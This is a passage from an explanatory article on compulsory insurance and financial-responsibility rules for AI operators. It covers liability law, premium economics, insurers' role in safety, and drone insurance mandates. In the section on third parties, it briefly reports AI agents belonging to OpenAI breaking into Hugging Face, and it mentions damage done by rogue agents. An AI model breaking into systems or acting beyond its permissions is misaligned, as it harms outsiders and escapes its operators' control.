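# Compulsory insurance and financial responsibility for AI operators

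## Liability, insurance and proof of ability to pay

Compulsory insurance for artificial intelligence requires firms that build or run AI systems to insure against the harm those systems do to other people. So far it has mostly been proposed rather than enacted. It is a type of financial responsibility requirement, a rule that makes a firm prove in advance that it could pay claims up to a set sum. The usual proof is an insurance policy, though a law may also accept a bond, a share in a common fund or the firm's own assets. Nearly every US state requires car owners to carry insurance. Weil (2026), a law professor, writes that contractors and nuclear operators must also show that they can pay for the harm they risk, and argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* for extending the principle to the most advanced AI.

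Liability, insurance and financial responsibility are separate matters, though debates about these rules often confuse them. Liability is a legal obligation to compensate someone, which a court enforces after harm has happened. Insurance is a contract under which an insurer takes on some of that cost for a fee. Financial responsibility is a duty to prove to the state beforehand that one can pay, whether or not any harm follows. For example, a driver who has never hit anyone still breaks the law by driving uninsured.

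Liability and insurance are separate, so a start-up with no policy can owe a victim $50 million, and another firm can hold a large policy for years without ever owing anything. A very rich developer might be able to pay most claims from its own funds, in which case the only open question is whether the law lets it prove that without buying insurance.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by their defective products, including software and AI systems, but does not require them to prove that they can pay. National law may not cap a manufacturer's liability to the injured person, and no contract may exclude it. If the liable firm is insolvent, the directive permits but does not require member states to compensate the victim through their own schemes.

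### How a liability policy works

Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to others, while fire insurance pays for damage to the policyholder's own property. Suppose a property company lets an AI system run the heating in its buildings. One freezing weekend the system shuts off the boilers, a pipe bursts, and the water ruins the stock of the shop next door. The company pays a premium of $30,000 a year for a liability policy. The policy has a deductible of $50,000, the part of each claim that the company bears itself, and a limit of $1 million, the most the insurer will pay above the deductible. If the shopkeeper sues and wins $400,000, the company pays $50,000 and the insurer pays $350,000.

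Now suppose the court awards $1.4 million. The company pays its $50,000, the insurer pays the full $1 million, and the company owes the remaining $350,000. If it can raise only $100,000 more before it goes bankrupt, the shopkeeper never receives the last $250,000. The company is judgment-proof for that amount, meaning that it doesn't have the money to pay it.

An insurer usually also has a duty to defend, which means it hires and pays the lawyers who contest the claim and often decides whether to settle. Under many policies the insurer pays legal fees on top of the limit, but under some it deducts them from the limit. If the insurer in the example spends $120,000 on lawyers and deducts that from the limit, $880,000 is left for the shopkeeper, whose unpaid loss grows to $370,000. A statute that requires "$1 million of cover" without saying whether legal fees count against the limit therefore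 leaves it unclear how much a victim can collect.

Exclusions, the kinds of loss an insurer will not pay for, matter at least as much. Deliberate harm is a standard exclusion, and an insurer may add others, such as cyberattacks or decisions made by an AI system. If its policy excluded AI decisions, the property company would owe the whole $400,000 of the smaller award, even though it had paid every premium. So a mandate has to specify which exclusions a qualifying policy may contain.

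Insurers write commercial liability cover one year at a time and adjust the premium as the business changes. For AI, Weil expects a policy to cover all of a developer's operations rather than one model, with the insurer reassessing the risk after a large change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to release a model's weights for anyone to download. Liability lasts much longer than a year. Under the European Union's directive, for example, an injured person generally has ten years from the product's arrival on the market to sue, and up to 25 if the injury is slow to emerge. Some policies cover harm that happens during the policy year, whenever the claim arrives, while others cover only claims that arrive during that year. A firm that let the second kind lapse in 2028 would have no cover for a 2029 lawsuit over a 2027 accident.

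### Cover by law, by contract and by choice

Most liability insurance is not required by statute. Weil notes that AI companies already buy cover for their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), that the reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and that underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, back policies for losses from chatbot errors. A firm that buys insurance voluntarily chooses a coverage limit that suits its own finances.

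Customers can also require liability insurance. A hospital that licenses a diagnostic tool might require the vendor to carry $5 million of coverage and produce a certificate every year. The hospital does this to protect itself. It may accept less coverage in return for a better price, and patients and bystanders have no say in that agreement.

Neither a firm nor its customers can waive insurance that the law requires, and the firm may not carry on the activity without it. This gives insurers considerable power over the activity. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of oil tankers. Nearly all major oil terminals refuse to let a tanker dock without liability cover for spills, collisions and injuries. When ships carrying Iranian oil lost access to that insurance, they could not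 unload, their owners would not take new cargoes, and Iran's exports plummeted. An insurance mandate for AI would probably work the same way, in effect banning any activity that no insurer will cover.

### Who is in the chain, and who is outside it

An AI system usually involves several parties. The developer trains the model or controls its design, the deployer uses the system for its own purpose, and the user gives it instructions. In the heating case, the developer is a software firm, the deployer is the property company, and the user is the caretaker who enters the weekend settings. The shopkeeper is an injured third party, someone who is harmed without having bought, run or agreed to anything.

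The parties to a contract can agree on who bears a loss. The French AI news site ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes them. Those customers can at least read the terms and decline. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Weil and Arnold, 2025), a set of comments on the state report of that name, would give developers, users and intermediaries wide freedom to shift liability among themselves, except for harm to third parties, who have no contract through which to bargain.

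Market pressure also fails to protect outsiders. Toaster buyers want a safe product because it might burn them, so the manufacturer has a commercial reason to pay for serious testing. But Weil argues that much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who are neither the developer nor the customer. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, recounts that in the summer of 2026 agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer was in a position to demand better precautions on Hugging Face's behalf. This is why insurance mandates usually aim to protect injured third parties, since the other parties can ask for insurance themselves.

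It can be unclear which firm must compensate a third party harmed by an AI system. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, finds few American precedents on who pays for damage by a rogue agent or how careful a developer must be. A model's behaviour depends on both the firm that trained it and the firm that deploys it, so each can blame the other. The European Union's product liability directive partly addresses this problem. The maker of a product and the maker of a defective component can both be liable for the full loss, so the victim can collect from whichever is solvent. A deployer that substantially modifies a system outside the original maker's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, is liable as a manufacturer.

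### Fault, strict liability and what an insurer has to pay for

Under fault-based liability, the victim must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. In September 2026, US senators were discussing a duty based on a similar idea, which would require AI companies to show that they take reasonable precautions against harm (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). Under strict liability, taking reasonable care is not a defence. A New Jersey bill, A5607, would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if they had exercised all reasonable care (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, would apply strict liability to frontier developers for catastrophes, on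 the ground that the law has always treated risks of this kind as abnormally dangerous.

The European Union's directive imposes strict liability, so the victim need not prove fault but must still prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Because few victims could explain how an AI system works internally, a court must presume the defect or the causal link if the victim shows that it is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption. It is also generally not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

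The directive also covers only a narrow range of losses. It compensates only natural persons, so Hugging Face, as a company, could not use it. The shopkeeper could not recover the ruined stock either, because the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. Purely financial loss does not trigger liability, so the directive would not cover most of what a banking agent might do wrong. Victims of these losses have to rely on other national law, which often requires them to prove fault.

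All this feeds directly into what insurance costs. Leaving aside the insurer's expenses and profit, the expected yearly cost of claims is roughly

*p* × *q* × *L*,

where *p* is the chance of an accident in the year, *q* the chance that the law then makes the policyholder pay, and *L* the size of the loss. Take a 2% chance of a $1 million accident. If victims can prove fault in one case out of four, the insurer expects to pay $5,000 a year. If liability is strict and every victim wins, it expects to pay $20,000. If the policyholder is never liable, *q* is zero and so is the expected payment, however dangerous the system may be.

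Weil and Arnold dispute the California draft report's suggestion that encouraging insurance might by itself lead AI companies to take account of the harm they do to society. They argue that a company that does not expect to be liable has no reason to buy liability cover and too little reason to reduce the risk. Forcing it to buy cover would not help, they say, because premiums would not reflect the danger. Liability can be missing because existing law has gaps, because a legislature has granted a safe harbour (immunity in return for meeting some standard), because federal law displaces state law, or because nobody enforces the rules. They wanted the report to pair insurance with clear liability rules, "especially for harms to non-users".

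Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in February 2026, shows how a legislature could set *q* to zero. According to the trade site PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, the bill would protect frontier developers from civil liability when someone uses their models to cause catastrophic harm, including events that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or destroy property worth $1 billion or more. Even if a protected developer held a billion-dollar liability policy, the insurer would owe nothing to victims of the events the bill exempts from liability.

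Before anyone can insure a payment, a rule has to establish who must pay whom, and after what event. This would be true even if a legislature ordered insurers to pay victims directly, with no lawsuit and no finding of fault. Workers' compensation does something close to this for injuries on the job, but the statute obliges the employer to provide the benefits, and the insurer takes over that obligation.

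### The law in December 2026

Neither the European Union nor the United States appears to have a general duty to insure AI. Existing mandates cover only particular machines and activities, such as drones and delivery robots.

In Europe, the new product liability rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Their only provision on insurance requires the Commission to report by 9 December 2030 on, among other things, whether product liability insurance is available. The European Parliament drafted an insurance mandate for high-risk AI in 2020, but it never became law. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the Parliament called for a new liability act, while the centre-right, as Stanciuc reports, held that the AI Act, the Union's main AI statute, was sufficient regulation.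 In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the same dispute with the Socialist member Brando Benifei, whose concerns include the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI value chain. The dispute is about who should be liable, a question that comes before whether anyone should have to prove they can pay.

The evidence for the United States is partly indirect. According to Eastland, the Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. California's main frontier AI statute, SB 53, requires large developers to report risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) observe in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the statute does not focus on making developers liable for harm. In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law that Dougherty (2026) describes in *Illinois Governor Signs AI Regulation Bill That Aims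 to Mitigate Risks* as modelled on bills in California and New York.

Activity in Congress is again mostly about liability. The AI LEAD Act would let people bring federal product liability claims against developers and deployers, according to *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* by the law firm Leake & Andersson. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, may be the bill closest to an insurance scheme. It would make the largest developers hire licensed outside auditors. Weil wants Congress to tie those audits to compulsory insurance, and says this would take an amendment.

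## Why require insurance: the argument and its evidence

The argument for making AI firms insure has four premises:

1. An AI system can do more harm than the firm responsible for it can pay for.
2. When a firm cannot pay, the threat of liability deters it too little, and its victims go uncompensated.
3. Firms will not buy enough insurance by choice.
4. Insurers will price the risk and monitor their customers well enough to outweigh moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss.

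Few people doubt that a large enough accident would bankrupt a small developer. Most of the disagreement is about whether insurers would make developers safer, because insurers in other fields have often done little to improve their customers' safety.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) gives four reasons for making insurance compulsory. First, developers cannot pay in full for the worst accidents. Second, the most successful developers are probably the ones that most underestimate the danger. Third, a requirement to insure stops safer firms from going without insurance and leaving insurers with only the dangerous ones. Fourth, insurers do some of a regulator's work because their own money is at stake. Trout now works for a start-up that sells AI insurance, but finished the research before joining it.

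### Harm larger than the firm's assets

An essay in Noema argues that if an AI system killed one million people, the compensation would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. At $1 million per death, the bill would be $1 trillion. All US property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of only about $1.1 trillion to cover every risk they insure (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*).

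An accident of that size is speculative, but very expensive computer failures have already happened. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026) puts the worldwide cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at about $10 billion and of the 2024 CrowdStrike outage at tens of billions.

Some developers could pay for a loss like that. In the 2025 article, Trout asks which of them could survive a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that private insurers would cover for one company. Based on mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive it, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Mistral and Cohere, with yearly revenues of about $30 million and $100 million, could not. It was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic could, because they would have had to raise the money from investors just after a disaster.

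Anthropic's revenue has since grown many times over, but a high valuation does not guarantee that victims could collect. Much of what an AI start-up owns is software, reputation and its employees' knowledge. California voids non-compete clauses, so those employees could leave soon after an accident, and a bankruptcy court cannot sell what they know. The first premise therefore holds for smaller developers, and for any developer if the harm is large enough, but it looks weak for a $20 billion accident at Google.

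### How limited assets weaken the incentive to take care

The economist Steven Shavell did much of the standard work on the judgment-proof problem, which arises when a firm can cause more harm than its assets can cover. Suppose that a developer has assets of $10 billion and runs a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. A precaution costing $200 million a year would halve that chance. It would reduce society's expected loss by 0.5% of $100 billion, or $500 million a year, which is more than it costs. But because the firm can lose only its $10 billion, its own expected loss would fall by just $50 million, so the firm doesn't take the precaution. If the accident happens, victims recover only a tenth of their losses.

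Now suppose the law requires $50 billion of cover, and the insurer charges exactly the expected cost of claims. The premium is $500 million a year without the precaution and $250 million with it, so the precaution saves the firm $250 million in premiums. It also saves the firm the same $50 million as before, because the harm exceeds the cover and the firm's own assets are still at risk. The total saving of $300 million is more than the precaution costs, so the firm takes it. If an accident happens anyway, victims collect $60 billion.

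This works only if the insurer can see the precaution and lowers the premium for it:

| Cover | Does the premium fall if the firm takes the precaution? | Firm's yearly gain, before the $200m cost | Does the firm act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No premium | $50m | No |
| $20bn | Yes | $150m | No |
| $50bn | Yes | $300m | Yes |
| $100bn | Yes | $500m | Yes |
| $50bn | No | $50m | No |
| $100bn | No | $0 | No |

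The firm needs at least $30 billion of cover before the precaution pays for itself, which is more than the $20 billion that Trout takes to be the market's limit. With $50 billion of cover, the firm takes the precaution as long as the premium reflects at least 60% of the reduction in risk, so the insurer does not have to assess that reduction perfectly.

Requiring insurance may make a firm less careful if it can already pay for the harm it causes. A developer with $100 billion of assets, all of it at risk, gains the full $500 million from the precaution, so it takes the precaution even without insurance. If the law makes that developer buy $70 billion of cover from an insurer that cannot see whether it takes the precaution, its gain falls to $150 million and it stops taking it.

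T. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that limited assets can make precautions cheaper for a firm, because if it goes bankrupt, the money it spent on them would have gone to its victims anyway. Shavell replied that this matters little when accidents are unlikely, and Trout agrees. The example leaves out this effect, which would be worth about $1 million a year, or 0.5% of $200 million.

The firm's expected future profits matter much more, because bankruptcy would cost the owners those profits as well as the firm's present assets. If they valued those profits at more than $30 billion, the precaution would be worth its price even without insurance. Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric have modelled this incentive to avoid bankruptcy, and Trout summarises the results. A firm that mainly fears a ruinous lawsuit may take even more care than one that could pay in full, but a firm that mainly fears poor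 business results spends even less on safety than the simple example suggests. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in the second group, because they worry more about falling behind a competitor than about a rare accident.

Trout doubts that inability to pay is the main reason the largest developers take too little care, a departure from the 2024 paper's argument. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. The 2025 article puts more weight on the race for market share and on competitors' ability to copy safety research without paying for it. It also notes that one firm's disaster could ruin the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident did for American nuclear power.

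If that is right, making these firms able to pay would not change much. The benefit of insurance would have to come from what insurers do, such as inspecting systems, funding research and refusing to cover reckless projects. So for the richest developers, the case for a mandate depends almost entirely on how well insurers do these things.

### Why firms might buy too little cover

In the example, a $50 billion policy is worthless to the firm's owners. If the accident happens, the insurer pays $50 billion, but the firm still owes another $50 billion and goes bankrupt, just as it would have without a policy. The owners would be spending $500 million a year entirely for the benefit of the accident's victims. This is the simplest reason to think that such a firm will not insure unless it has to.

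Firms may also misjudge the risk. People often round very small probabilities down to zero, and research on managers finds similar habits inside companies. Trout expects AI developers to face a version of the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. The leader in a race to build powerful AI may likewise be the firm that most underestimated the danger, and a firm that thinks a catastrophe nearly impossible has no reason to insure against one. Experience would soon correct this mistake if accidents were frequent, but when catastrophes are rare, the firm may learn of its mistake only after the damage is done. An insurance premium charges the firm every year based on the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of the firm's own.

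Insurers can suffer from the same winner's curse, since the insurer that most underestimates a risk will quote the lowest price and win the customer. Trout argues that surviving insurers have learned to charge extra when they are uncertain.

Adverse selection is another reason to require insurance. If mostly dangerous firms buy cover, premiums rise, safer firms leave, and premiums rise again. A mandate keeps the safer firms in. Trout was less sure of this argument in 2025 than in 2024, because in some insurance markets cautious customers buy cover and overconfident ones go without. In those markets, a mandate may just make careful customers subsidise careless ones. Nobody seems to know which pattern would hold among AI firms.

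It is also unclear how much of the present gap in cover is the developers' choice. According to the 2025 article, their existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. In the 2026 piece, Trout writes that OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy enough cover, because insurers are balking at the multibillion-dollar lawsuits against them. Requiring insurance can make reluctant firms seek cover, but it doesn't by itself get insurers to offer it.

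### When insurers reduce harm

Trout's general model starts with how careful a firm would be without insurance. If markets and courts worked perfectly, the firm would already take the right amount of care, and insurance could only make things worse. Insurance can therefore reduce harm only where limited assets, a race with competitors or some other problem has made the firm too careless.

Insurance makes the firm less careful through moral hazard, and a larger policy can strengthen this effect. But the insurer's efforts to avoid paying claims make the firm more careful. Harm falls overall only if those efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

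An insurer can reduce risk by setting a deductible, charging risky customers more, inspecting them, or refusing to sell unless they adopt certain safeguards. It can also pay for research that makes the whole activity safer. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags.

Once an insurer has sold a policy, every accident it prevents saves it money, so it has a reason to make its customers safer. Competition weakens that incentive, because if one insurer spends heavily on making a customer safer, a competitor that spent nothing can offer that customer a lower price the following year. Trout therefore expects more effort on prevention from a monopoly insurer and from a mutual, which its policyholders own.

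American Nuclear Insurers has a monopoly on some of the cover that US nuclear plants must carry. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases premiums partly on what the inspectors find. Yet it was already insuring the industry when the Three Mile Island reactor partly melted down in 1979. Trout concedes that sceptics have a point, but notes that no one can say how many such accidents there would have been without the insurer.

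People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million, because studying one large customer costs less than studying thousands of small ones. Trout also expects insurers to help more where the victims are third parties, whom market pressure protects least. For these reasons, Trout wants any mandate to apply only to a few frontier developers and to cover only catastrophes.

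Other features of AI are difficult for insurers, who struggle when technology changes quickly, when harm takes years to appear, and when the loss involves a criminal. The involvement of criminals is a problem for the argument because it is part of some of the worst scenarios, such as a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon.

Insurers can also cut their costs without making anyone safer. After a cyberattack, some provide lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company, because a report could be used as evidence of negligence. This helps the company in court but makes it more likely to repeat its mistake. Trout proposes requiring disclosure and holding developers strictly liable for catastrophes, so that insurers have less to gain from hiding what went wrong.

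### What happened with cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, expect AI insurers to fail the way cyber insurers did. In 2002 California passed the first US law requiring companies to report leaks of personal data. Lawsuits followed, and companies bought insurance to pay for them. By 2012 the Department of Homeland Security was asking experts how to help the cyber insurance market grow. The hope was that insurers would use their claims records to learn which defences worked and charge less to customers that adopted them.

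The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that it did little to improve security. Insurers rely mainly on long questionnaires about, for example, whether a company uses multi-factor authentication (a second identity check besides the password). A company can truthfully answer yes even if it forgot to turn this on for some old accounts. Finding such gaps takes expensive technical work, so most insurers set the premium by the customer's revenue and industry. A company that improves its security therefore pays the same as before, as in the worked example where the insurer cannot see the precaution.

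Cyber insurers also had poor data, because companies did not report many attacks and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them, and they raised premiums sharply. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same difficulties with AI. The publicly known AI harms are mostly the ones that firms could not hide. Many businesses also depend on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims from a large share of an insurer's customers at once. CSIS similarly finds that insurers cannot see which AI models their customers run, or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist.

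Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should regulate AI directly, starting with audits, tests and compulsory reports of harm. They point out that the United States passed a law to collect reports of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure only in 2022, after waiting ten years for insurers to collect them.

Trout replies that cyber insurance has improved. Some insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously, and they broadly agree on a few safeguards to require of every customer. Trout also argues that AI risks are easier to study than nuclear risks once were, because testers can attack an AI system cheaply but can't do that to a working reactor. Even with very little data, nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated about one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation. Their estimate turned out to be the right order of magnitude, while a government report of the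 time had estimated one for every 20,000 years.

These points show that insurers can get better at measuring risk, but not that cyber insurance has reduced the number of successful attacks. Trout also notes that cyber insurance is profitable, and that claims came to only 32.4% of premiums in 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack. That is consistent with Schwarcz and Wolff's argument that crude pricing "may suffice to keep insurers solvent" but gives customers no reason to be safer. The nuclear comparison is also limited, because a reactor changes far less from one year to the next than a frontier AI model does.

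A better reply, from Trout, is that even crude premiums discourage excessive activity. Suppose the developer in the example could halve its risk by halving the number of places where it deploys its system, but would lose $200 million a year in profit. Uninsured, it would save only $50 million in expected losses, so it would not cut back. Now suppose it has $50 billion of cover, which the insurer prices purely by scale, without knowing anything about the firm's safety practices. Halving deployment would then also save $250 million in premiums, so the developer would cut back.

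In that case, the world is safer because less AI is in use, while each system is as dangerous as before. That is a benefit if firms are deploying AI too widely. But a tax on scale could reduce use in much the same way without an insurer, although it would not by itself compensate victims.

### Evidence from oil wells, fuel tanks and cars

Small firms run many of the oil and gas wells in Texas. A small firm that pollutes the groundwater can go bankrupt instead of paying for the clean-up. In 2001 Texas made it harder to avoid paying by tightening its rules on bonds, which guarantee that money will be available. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses state records to study what happened after the change.

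Before the change, a producer could avoid posting a bond by paying a fee of 3% of the bond's value or by pledging personal property. According to a 2003 Texas Legislature bill analysis, the new law raised the fee to 12.5%, ended the personal property option, and scheduled the fee option to end in September 2004. For a firm otherwise needing a $50,000 bond, the fee rose from $1,500 to $6,250.

The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) describes the main comparison, between violations of water protection rules in the two years before the change and the two years after. Violations by small drillers fell noticeably, while those by large drillers did not change meaningfully. This is what the judgment-proof argument predicts, because the large firms could already pay for their accidents and the rule gave them no new reason to take care. A general improvement in drilling would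 probably have reduced violations in both groups.

Some of the improvement came from firms closing. Boomhower's *Online Appendix* estimates that the rule raised the share of firms leaving the industry by 4.5 to 5.8 percentage points, from a base of about 10 to 12%. The drillers with the worst environmental records left, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

Some of the firms that left may not have been dangerous, though. According to the Texas House Research Organization, supporters of a 2003 bill to loosen the rules said that many small producers could not get bonds at a reasonable price in the insurance market after the September 11, 2001, attacks.

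The Texas result is good evidence that firms take more care when they can no longer escape their debts, but weaker evidence about insurers. A driller generally has to repay the company that issued its bond, so a bond creates less moral hazard than a liability policy. For AI, the closest parallel is a small developer or deployer with few assets. Google looks more like the large drillers, whose behaviour did not change. Many other firms can take over a small driller's wells when it closes, but if one of the handful of frontier developers closed, the rest would gain a good deal of market power.

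More recent work on oil wells suggests how firms might get around a mandate. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that US firms often sell wells that earn little, and that the buyers tend to have lower revenues. The wells keep producing about as much as similar wells, but the new owners are less likely to seal them at the end of their lives. Sealing a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. An AI firm might similarly move its riskiest system into a subsidiary with few assets, which a mandate limited to large companies would not cover.

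Underground fuel tanks allow a comparison between private insurance and public funds. Tank owners in the United States must show that they can pay for leaks, and some have used private insurers and others state funds. A private insurer can give owners a reason to replace an old tank by charging more to cover it than a new one, but a fund that charges everyone the same rate gives them no such reason. Trout makes this criticism of the federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, whose main income is a fixed tax on each barrel of oil.

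Trout cites several studies, including a 2011 study of these tanks by Haitao Yin, Alexander Pfaff and Howard Kunreuther, as evidence that insurance reduces harm from severe pollution such as spills and tank leaks. But for small, frequent pollution, one study found that environmental liability insurance made firms' performance worse, and another found at best a weak improvement.

Fuel tanks are much easier to insure than AI. An insurer can find out a tank's age and material, and enough tanks have leaked to show which kinds fail. Nobody yet knows which features of an AI model predict a catastrophe. The comparison supports the narrower claim that charging every developer the same rate would waste whatever insurers do learn.

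The evidence on cars is the most discouraging for supporters of a mandate. According to Trout, a 2004 paper by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia on how insurance and liability laws affect traffic deaths found strong evidence of moral hazard. This is striking because drivers can die in their own accidents, which ought to keep them careful even when insured. An AI developer's executives usually face no such danger from their products.

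Other research on drivers is less discouraging. Some states have no-fault systems, in which a driver's own insurer pays for injuries regardless of who caused the crash. Studies have found no conclusive evidence that these states have more accidents than others. Trout also describes a study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman of drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and the drivers who signed up became 30% safer.

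A car insurer has millions of small customers and cannot afford to study each one closely, but an insurer with five frontier developers as customers could, if they gave it access. The traffic deaths are therefore a more direct warning about a mandate for thousands of small businesses that use AI, each with a cheap policy and an insurer that never examines its systems.

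## Insurance already required for drones, delivery robots and AI trials

Some operators of drones and pavement delivery robots must already carry insurance, as must companies in Russia that test AI under relaxed rules. The required coverage is tiny compared with the harms people fear from frontier AI, but a few words in these mandates can decide whether a victim receives any compensation.

### Drones in Europe

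The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 785/2004* (2004) requires airlines and other aircraft operators to insure against harm to passengers and third parties whenever they fly within, into, out of or over a member state. It does not use the word "drone", but it covers drones because they are aircraft. It exempts kites, parachutes, captive balloons and "model aircraft" that weigh less than 20 kg at take-off. It does not define a model aircraft, so it is unclear from the text alone whether a 5 kg drone that photographs roofs for money counts as one. The preamble lets member states add rules on points the regulation leaves open, so a hobbyist with a light drone has to check national law.

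The minimum cover for harm to third parties depends on the aircraft's maximum take-off mass. It is set in Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), an International Monetary Fund unit whose value follows a basket of major currencies.

| Maximum take-off mass | Minimum cover per accident (million SDRs) |
|---|---|
| Under 500 kg | 0.75 |
| 500 to under 1,000 kg | 1.5 |
| 1,000 to under 2,700 kg | 3 |
| 2,700 to under 6,000 kg | 7 |
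| 6,000 to under 12,000 kg | 18 |
| 12,000 to under 25,000 kg | 80 |
| 25,000 to under 50,000 kg | 150 |
| 50,000 to under 200,000 kg | 300 |
| 200,000 to under 500,000 kg | 500 |
| 500,000 kg and over | 700 |

A courier company's delivery drone with a maximum take-off mass of 30 kg falls in the lightest band, so the company needs cover of 750,000 SDRs, or €780,000 at the March 2008 rate of €1.04 per SDR (European Commission, 2008). If the company bought only this minimum and a court awards €900,000 to a cyclist badly injured when the drone lost power, the insurer pays €780,000 and the company owes the other €120,000. The minimum applies per accident and to each aircraft, so another full €780,000 is available if a second drone from the same fleet crashes that afternoon.

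According to the Commission's report, the scale reflects the relationship between an aircraft's weight and the damage it could do to third parties. For drones, it reflects this only loosely, since a 30 kg drone and a 450 kg one need the same cover, though the heavier one could do far more damage. Across the whole table, the minimum cover at the top of each weight band is roughly 1,000 to 3,200 SDRs per kilogram, so it rises roughly in proportion to mass.

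The regulation also requires policies to cover war, terrorism, hijacking, sabotage and unlawful seizure of the aircraft, though non-commercial operators of aircraft under 500 kg can leave out war and terrorism. The courier's insurer would therefore probably have to pay if a criminal took control of the drone and a court held the courier liable for the resulting harm.

The operator is whoever has lasting control over the aircraft's use. The law presumes this to be the person on the aircraft register unless that person proves otherwise, so a victim starts with a named person to claim against. An operator who leases the drone from someone else still needs insurance.

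Operators may have to deposit an insurance certificate with the national authority, which must stop an aircraft from taking off if it is not satisfied that adequate cover exists. This sanction is strong at an airport but much weaker against a drone that can take off from a car park with no official present. The regulation also creates no fund for victims of uninsured aircraft like the guarantee funds that pay victims of uninsured drivers.

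The regulation also does not make anyone liable. The Commission noted in 2008 that the EU had no common rules on liability to third parties on the ground, and that several member states required victims to prove a tort. In those countries, the cyclist could lose the case and collect nothing, even if the courier was fully insured.

The United Kingdom kept the European Union's regulation when it left the Union. The British version gives the Secretary of State some powers that other bodies used to hold, such as setting a lower minimum level of cover for passengers in small private aircraft. The United States seems to have no equivalent federal insurance requirement for small drones.

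### China's two attempts at a drone mandate

China's interim regulations on unmanned aircraft took effect on 1 January 2024. One article of the regulations requires owners to register under their real names and another covers liability insurance, according to The Nanjinger's *Drone Users in China Beware; New Regulations are Now in Effect* (2024). Caixin Global's *China Plans to Make Liability Insurance Mandatory for Drones by 2027* (2026) reports that the insurance duty applies to both commercial and non-commercial flights.

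Yet in February 2026 the authorities announced that they would establish compulsory drone liability insurance by 2027. (Re)in Asia's *NFRA* (2026) reports the same date, with a basic framework for insuring low-altitude aviation to follow by 2030. A mandate had already come into force two years before the announcement. The most likely explanation for the new one is that the 2024 rule created a duty to insure without the systems to administer it. The new plan would make insurance part of flight management, have regulators check cover after accidents, and vary policies by the drone's use and risk.

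Science and Technology Daily's *China Releases Mandatory Drone Standards* (2025) describes two compulsory Chinese national standards, in force since May 2026, on real-name registration and on identifying drones in operation. An insurer or victim needs both to trace a crashed drone to its owner.

GMT8 Press reports that a compulsory scheme in Chongqing began with a policy providing 42.6 million yuan of cover for one company's 194 drones. The average of about 220,000 yuan per drone is a small fraction of the European minimum. The policy covers mid-air collisions, operators' mistakes, sudden bad weather and loss of the communication link.

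These mandates apply to the operator, but a drone can also crash because the manufacturer built it badly. A Swiss Re Institute summary of policies on sale in China lists separate product liability cover for firms that make, modify, repair or sell drones.

### Delivery robots on American pavements

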